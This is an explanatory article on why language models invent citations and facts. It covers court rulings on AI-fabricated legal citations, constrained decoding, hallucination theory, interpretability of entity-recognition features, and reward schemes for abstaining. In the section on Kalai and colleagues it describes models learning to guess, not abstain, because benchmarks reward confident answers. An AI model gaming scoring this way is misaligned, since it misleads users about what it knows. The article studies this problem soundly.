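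An overall accuracy of 97% doesn't prove that any model has reached this point, because it includes claims that the opinion does support. The models were worse at detecting missing support than direct contradictions, and they sometimes accepted unsupported claims even when given the full opinion. Invented but plausible citations reduced their performance most, which is a good reason to run an ordinary lookup first.

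### Rulings about real cases

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal costs, shows how a correction can remove the visible sign of an error without fixing it. On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected brief.

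In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, found that the correction had removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For instance, the new brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have financial interests aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is a real Delaware decision from 2002, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that principle.

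The lawyer replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. *Perconti* was real but did not support them. In July, Will ordered him to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions, and whether he had read the opinions before filing the correction. The court later fined him but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

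Without the quotation marks, the false statements were harder to detect automatically. A program that searches each cited opinion for the quoted words could have flagged them in the first brief, but it would have found no quotations to check in the second. The plaintiffs still won the part of the dispute the brief addressed. As with a misgrounded answer, the conclusion can be right even when the cited authority doesn't support it.

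In Leiske, a person made the misleading correction, so the case doesn't show what a model does when a check fails. A May 2026 ruling comes closer. According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that misrepresented earlier rulings or did not appear in them. Claude may have added these while correcting the draft, or the clerk may have missed them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

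Other judges have described the same kind of error. In July 2025, Michigan federal judge F. Kay Behm's *Consolidated Opinion and Order Imposing Sanctions for Use of Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* penalized the misuse of AI in two related lawsuits. The briefs cited real cases but attached fabricated quotations or summaries to them.

A simple word search can sometimes expose a false summary. In an order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a court discussed a filing that cited *Henson* for a rule about unfair conduct under Florida's consumer protection act. *Henson* is a real case, but it was about a buyer who wanted a review of his claim under the lemon law, which protects people who buy defective cars. The court observed that neither the act's abbreviation nor the words "unfair", "deceptive" and "regulation" appear in it.

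### Three kinds of error in Charlotin's database

Charlotin tags each ruling with the types of error that the filing contained. The tags distinguish material that doesn't exist, false quotations, and real sources that the filing misrepresented. The entry for *Mata* in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* already has all three, so real but misrepresented cases have been part of the problem from the beginning. These nine entries come from four periods, and most of the errors concern case law, though a few involve statutes or legal commentary:

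| Ruling | Date | Invented | False quotations | Misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Martin v. Hawaii* | September 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | July 2025 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ontario tribunal case | July 2025 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Baden-Württemberg court case | July 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas case against Pamela Bondi and others | November 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
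| *McNae v. ARAG* | November 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *LaRoche v. Sterett* | November 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Matter of Matos* | November 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Charlotin records no invented case in the last two rulings. In one, the Vermont Supreme Court dealt with a single false quotation, and in the other, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer who had misrepresented three cases. Nine rulings, the last four of them from the same day, are far too few to establish a shift from invented cases to misused real ones, which one would expect if more lawyers were looking up cases before filing.

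Anyone can download the whole database and count the tags by month, but even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because the database contains only errors that somebody noticed and a court then discussed. Charlotin warns, in a description reproduced by beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database does not track all fake citations.

Misrepresented cases can make up a larger share of court rulings on false citations even when lawyers file no more of them, because courts may be catching more. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs a year that cite an invented case and another 100 that misrepresent a real one. If courts catch 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, misrepresented cases make up 20% of the rulings. If opposing lawyers then read the cited cases more carefully and courts catch 40 of the second group, the share rises to 33%. Something like this may be happening. In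 *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, Barago (2026) urges lawyers to check whether their opponents' authorities exist and whether they support the stated point.

Judges also have to decide whether AI was responsible. Charlotin lists the use of AI only as "implied" for several entries, including two from July 2025. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before chatbots existed, so a misrepresented case on its own is weak evidence of AI use, much weaker than an invented case. Filings that misrepresent real cases but invent none may therefore be missing from the database more often than others. As judges become more familiar with such errors, they may attribute more of them to AI, which would again change the mix of tags without any change in the filings.

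The total number of rulings is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It was 160 on July 1, 2025, according to a French news headline that Charlotin lists, and grew almost fourteenfold in a little over 15 months. More people were using AI for legal work during that time, but courts were also looking harder, and the database had become known well enough that people reported cases to it. Charlotin has also used the database to develop a citation checker, which he demonstrates on request, so he may have a commercial interest in the subject.

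### Can a reader find the error?

A real but wrong citation can be easier to check than an invented one, because the reader can open the case and see whether it says what is claimed. Sceptics argue that it is also more dangerous, because it looks sound. When a search finds no case, the case may be invented, but the citation may also contain a typing error, or the database may be incomplete. In the order about *Henson*, the court searched Westlaw for another Florida decision cited in the same filing and found nothing, but the person who had cited it replied that the case did exist.

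Reading a real case cited for a false claim may also give the reader the right answer, which an invented citation cannot do. In the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching a car for the driver's documents, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. The same tool described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the state's supreme court struck the law down.

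This helps only if someone opens the case and understands it. In Leiske, the defendants' lawyers objected to the corrected brief the day it was filed, but they had a client to defend and already knew which passages to check. A person without a lawyer may not know how to read an opinion or tell the court's decision from one side's argument. The AI tools sometimes confused the two as well. When someone asks a chatbot for legal advice outside a lawsuit, no opponent checks the answer.

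Magesh and colleagues point out that checking every proposition and citation by hand uses up much of the time the tools are supposed to save. A lookup can find most of the invented cases automatically, which leaves more time to read the real ones. But a lawyer who takes a successful lookup as a reason not to read the case will miss the errors that remain.

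## Whether anything changes the model's own tendency to invent

A restriction that applies only while a model writes doesn't change the model's weights, so the model behaves as it did before once the restriction is removed. For example, the toy recommender that Liao and colleagues fine-tuned still named unlisted products when it ran without the prefix tree that restricted its output.

Training can change what a model writes when no list restricts it, as it did for package names and product codes. A list can fix the problem if a model writes unlisted names because it has learned the right answer but words it differently from the list, but it mostly hides the problem if the model never learned the answer and is guessing.

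### Right answer, wrong wording

*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much models know, regardless of how they word their answers. It introduces a set of 19,137 questions, such as which teams Lionel Messi has played for, with answers from YAGO, a cleaned-up subset of Wikidata. Each team, person or place has one official name, based on its Wikipedia title, so "PSG" can be marked wrong even though it is the right club.

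Eleven models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, answered questions with and without a restriction, and their weights stayed the same. For each kind of question in the restricted run, the software put the official names of all of YAGO's answers in a prefix tree. The model could write one or more of these names, with separators between them. For two of the models, the researchers also tried a much larger tree, which held the answers to every kind of question in the set. The table gives F1, averaged over 50 kinds of question.

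| What the model may write | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| Any of 3.6 million official names | 29.1 | 35.8 |
| Only names that fit the kind of question | 33.0 | 46.0 |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what models know. On a harder set of questions, the larger model's score rose from 8.7 to 32.0. The tree doesn't show which answer belongs to which question, so apart from lucky guesses, the extra right answers must come from what the model had already learned.

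Exact matching rejects some free answers that are hardly wrong. Asked what the Washington Square Arch is made from, a model wrote a sentence saying marble, but the official answer was "Tuckahoe marble". Another answer named the right broadcaster of the series *Doom Patrol* but added a second one. El Hamdani and colleagues cite an earlier study of legal questions in which Mistral 7B's F1 rose from 7.8% to 60.1% solely because the scoring accepted variants of the right answer.

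The gains in the table reflect both wording and a hint, however, because the smallest trees limit the model to answers of the right kind. On questions about a singer's voice type, the model can choose only among voice types, and its score rose from zero to 45.3%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, official names alone added 3.5 points, and narrowing them to the kind of question added another 10.2. For the smaller model, official names accounted for most of the gain, 8.3 of 12.2 points. Always giving the most common answer to each kind of question scores only 5.1, so blind guessing explains little of the gain. An educated guess could do better, for example by inferring someone's nationality from their surname.

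The split between the two gains is also rough. Token-by-token blocking can keep a model that starts with a wrong word from reaching the right name, especially in a tree of 3.6 million names, so the middle row may understate what the models have learned.

Even with the smallest trees, about half of the larger model's names were still wrong, although all of them were real and suited the type of question. Wording can't explain those errors. A few may be correct answers that YAGO lacks, but the model probably made most of them because it didn't know the answer or couldn't retrieve it.

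### Why models guess at rarely seen facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. All three answers are real dates, so restricting the model to real dates would not have changed them.

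Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Suppose a classifier sees a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half random false ones. Any language model can do this job: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

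$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements in what the model writes, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. A well-calibrated model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

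Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it. To estimate how often a question will concern a fact that the training text never mentions, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In full, with $N$ training examples, a share $s$ of facts seen once and at least $E$ possible wrong answers per question, the bound is

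$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with a probability of at least 99%. For a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates per person and $s = 20\%$, it guarantees an error rate of about 18%.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that left out the user's question and the option of answering "I don't know". Their opening example was references to articles that don't exist. The theory fits the finding that models name famous films and papers far more reliably than obscure ones. But it gives no exact rate for titles, because a title, unlike a birthday, is partly predictable from its subject.

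The bound applies to calibrated models just after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is avoidable, because a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. They argue that later training fails to produce this caution because of how developers score models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The usual scores for entity linkers have the same flaw when they count "None of the candidates" as an error.

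As a remedy, they propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The first half of this account rests on proofs, but the second is an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under two scoring rules to see whether the rules make the predicted difference.

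### When the model has to pick something

A list with no "none of these" entry turns every request into an exam question that the model can't leave blank. Kalai and colleagues have a theorem for such questions too. If each has exactly one right answer among at least $C$ options, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt},$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error rate that any classifier built from that type of model can reach when it sorts right answers from wrong ones. There is no calibration term, so the bound holds however developers train the model afterwards. If the best such classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the model must choose wrongly at least 10% of the time with two options, 15% with four and almost 20% with thousands.

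Their example is an old kind of model that looks only at the previous two words. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", which are both good English. Both sentences end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart and gets at least half of its completions wrong.

If a model has never seen a fact and all $C$ options look equally likely to it, it picks the right one $1/C$ of the time. The share $r$ of formerly invented answers that become real but wrong is then $1 - 1/C$, or 99.7% for a choice among 365 dates and 75% for a shortlist of four. Even 75% is far above the weaker checker's threshold of 40%. Models usually know something about the answer, so real values of $r$ should be lower. But the calculation shows why a short list of good candidates can help much more than a complete list of real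 names, as it did for the larger Llama model.

### Can a model tell that a name is unfamiliar?

How a model responds to something that doesn't exist depends on the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on made-up terms and entities. The models wrongly accepted these as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and made up an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Llama's low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to decline, since models that declined more often on invented things also tended to decline more often on real ones.

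These results suggest that some models have information about what exists that they don't use when they answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such information inside two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

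For all four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The clearest features were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were active more often on these.

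The researchers then changed the features while the model was answering. Their test used 100 questions about unknown entities.

- Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.
- Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced the number of refusals. The unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with this change it made up an answer.
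- Altering the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" signal greatly reduced refusals.

The first two changes act only while the model is running. The third is permanent, and it made the model more likely to invent. The "unknown" signal has the opposite effect, and appears to work partly by weakening the model's retrieval of facts about the entity. The features came from the model before chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to declining to answer. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also strong, roughly twice the size of the model's normal activity at the point where they were applied.

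This signal would be a poor substitute for a list. "Unknown" means that the model could not recall facts about a name, which is also true of many real but obscure books. A filter based on the signal would probably remove those along with the invented ones, and so favour famous names even more. Ferrando and colleagues also measured the signal on names in the question, whereas a recommender would need it for names the model is about to write.

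In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to answer by giving ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the score of the most likely token that begins an ordinary answer with that of the most likely token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

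The difference also leaned more towards answering on the answerable question in about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with averages ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues traced whether a model answers or abstains to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network. Components that promote answering act mostly in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the components that promote abstaining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrong refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

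Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. A small classifier that saw each component's contribution separately decided correctly in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the model itself, and wrong refusals fell to 12.7%. A similar classifier that read randomly chosen components did about as well as the model alone. The model therefore has useful information that doesn't reach its answer.

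This classifier is another outside check that leaves the model unchanged. It might help decide when a restricted system should answer "none of these", although Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested it on unanswerable questions, not on invented names. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Training with the list switched on

A developer can also apply the list during training, in the hope that the model learns to use only the listed names. One step in RecLM, the recommender by Liao and colleagues, does this with a "scope mask". Whether the mask teaches the model to avoid unlisted names depends on the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

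Write $z_k$ for the model's raw score for token $k$, $y$ for the correct next token and $A$ for the set of tokens that the prefix tree allows. The ordinary loss and the masked loss are

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_{\text{all } k} e^{z_k}, \qquad L_A = -z_y + \log \sum_{k \in A} e^{z_k}.$$

Training changes each score in proportion to the derivative of the loss, with the sign reversed. For the ordinary loss, the derivative is $\pi_k$ for every wrong token, where $\pi_k$ is the token's probability. The more likely a wrong token is, the harder training pushes it down, whether or not it is on the list. For the masked loss,

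$$\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} q_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y,\\ q_k & \text{if } k \text{ is another allowed token},\\ 0 & \text{if } k \text{ is blocked}, \end{cases}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability after blocking and renormalising. Blocked tokens don't appear in the sum, so their scores get no direct correction.

The earlier example of the novel shows the difference. Treat each title as a single token with its own score.

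| | Made-up title | Wrong real title | Right title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Push from the ordinary loss | −0.90 | −0.06 | +0.96 |
| Push from the masked loss | 0 | −0.60 | +0.60 |

Suppose masked training continues until the restricted model gives the right title 99% of the time. The right title's score has then risen by as much as the wrong one's has fallen, and the made-up title's score hasn't changed. Without the list, the same model would write the right title 35% of the time and the made-up one 65%, down from 90%. This improvement comes entirely from the right title's higher score.

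In a real network, tokens share weights, so training that changes one token's score also shifts others, and blocked tokens could end up more or less likely than in this example. Still, the formula suggests that, without the tree, a recommender trained with the masked loss should name more unlisted toys than one trained on the same examples with the ordinary loss.

This is an inference that Liao and colleagues' results don't test, because they report recommendations from the mask-trained versions only with the tree on. With the tree on, the masked loss improved the hit rate from 0.1400 to 0.1443 for films and from 0.0581 to 0.0605 for toys, and made almost no difference for games. It helped more when the catalogue changed, raising the hit rate of a model trained on toys and tested on films from 0.0743 to 0.0953. Switching off the tree and comparing the out-of-catalogue rates of versions trained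 with and without the masked loss would be an easy way to test the inference.

The closest existing test comes from computer games. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, an agent picks a square of the map and gives an order to the unit there, but most squares are empty. The researchers used a mask during training to block squares without a usable unit, then removed the mask. They show that blocked choices get a gradient of zero, as in RecLM.

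| Map | Reward with mask | Reward without mask | Empty squares chosen per game without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasts at most 200 steps, so about three-quarters of the agents' choices on the largest map were invalid. The agents had still learned something about validity. Usually only 2 of that map's 576 squares held a usable unit, so an agent choosing at random would pick one about once in 300 tries.

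Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask and deducted points for invalid choices. These agents nearly always learned to avoid empty squares, but on all but the smallest map they collected at most one point, against 40 with the mask. Training with the mask taught agents the task but left most of the invalid choices in place. A language model may behave differently because it has already read many real names, whereas game agents start with no knowledge.

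Direct correction can also have side effects. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that when an agent trains without a mask, corrections for invalid actions spread through shared features and suppress the same actions in situations where they are valid. Similarly, a model trained not to write *Silver Lantern* could become less likely to write a real book title containing "Lantern".

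*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The model writes several candidate outputs under a restriction, and a frozen copy of the model scores them. Training then adjusts the model's unrestricted probabilities, which are calculated over all tokens, including blocked ones. The method compares the candidates with one another and gives them weights that add up to zero. At the first token, where all the candidates have the same context, the direct effects of this comparison on any blocked token therefore cancel out, but later in the output they may not.

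GrammarRL improved on ordinary constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model. Tuccio and colleagues kept the restriction on in all these tests, so the gains don't show what the trained models would write without it.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Other researchers train models to abstain, which comes closer to testing Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a three-level reward in which abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer earns −1. The model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above average.

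Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an invention earns −1. In a group of four responses with one right answer, one "I don't know" and two inventions, the average reward is −0.25. The abstention is 0.25 above the average, so training makes abstaining more likely, while the inventions are 0.75 below it, so training discourages them. If every response except a right answer earns −1, the average is −0.5, and training discourages the abstention as much as the inventions.

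Under the three-level reward, a guess with a chance $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, which beats the zero earned by abstaining when $p$ is above 50%. If abstaining earns $b$ instead, the threshold becomes $(1+b)/2$. Setting $b$ to 0.5 rewards the model for answering only when it is at least 75% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models and datasets.

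*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question during training, using the model's several attempts as a sign of whether it knows the answer. Accuracy stayed the same, and the method had the best abstention scores in five of six categories of a standard test. However, it did better than a fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, so the advantage of adjusting the reward is modest.

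Unlike a list, this kind of training changes the model's weights, so it can reduce the model's own tendency to invent without a filter at the output. It mainly teaches the model when to hold back. In the terms used earlier, it moves $f$ to $a$, but a model that has never seen the right name still can't supply it. These experiments used general question sets, so they don't show how much the same training would reduce invented packages or court cases.

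A verified list can undo this training. Suppose a model trained to be cautious assigns a probability of 0.85 to "I don't know" for the novel request, 0.06 to a made-up title, 0.05 to the wrong real title and 0.04 to the right one. A tree that contains only real titles blocks the first two, so the system recommends the wrong book 56% of the time. If the developer adds "I don't know" to the tree, the system gives that answer 90% of the time and recommends the wrong book 5% of the time.
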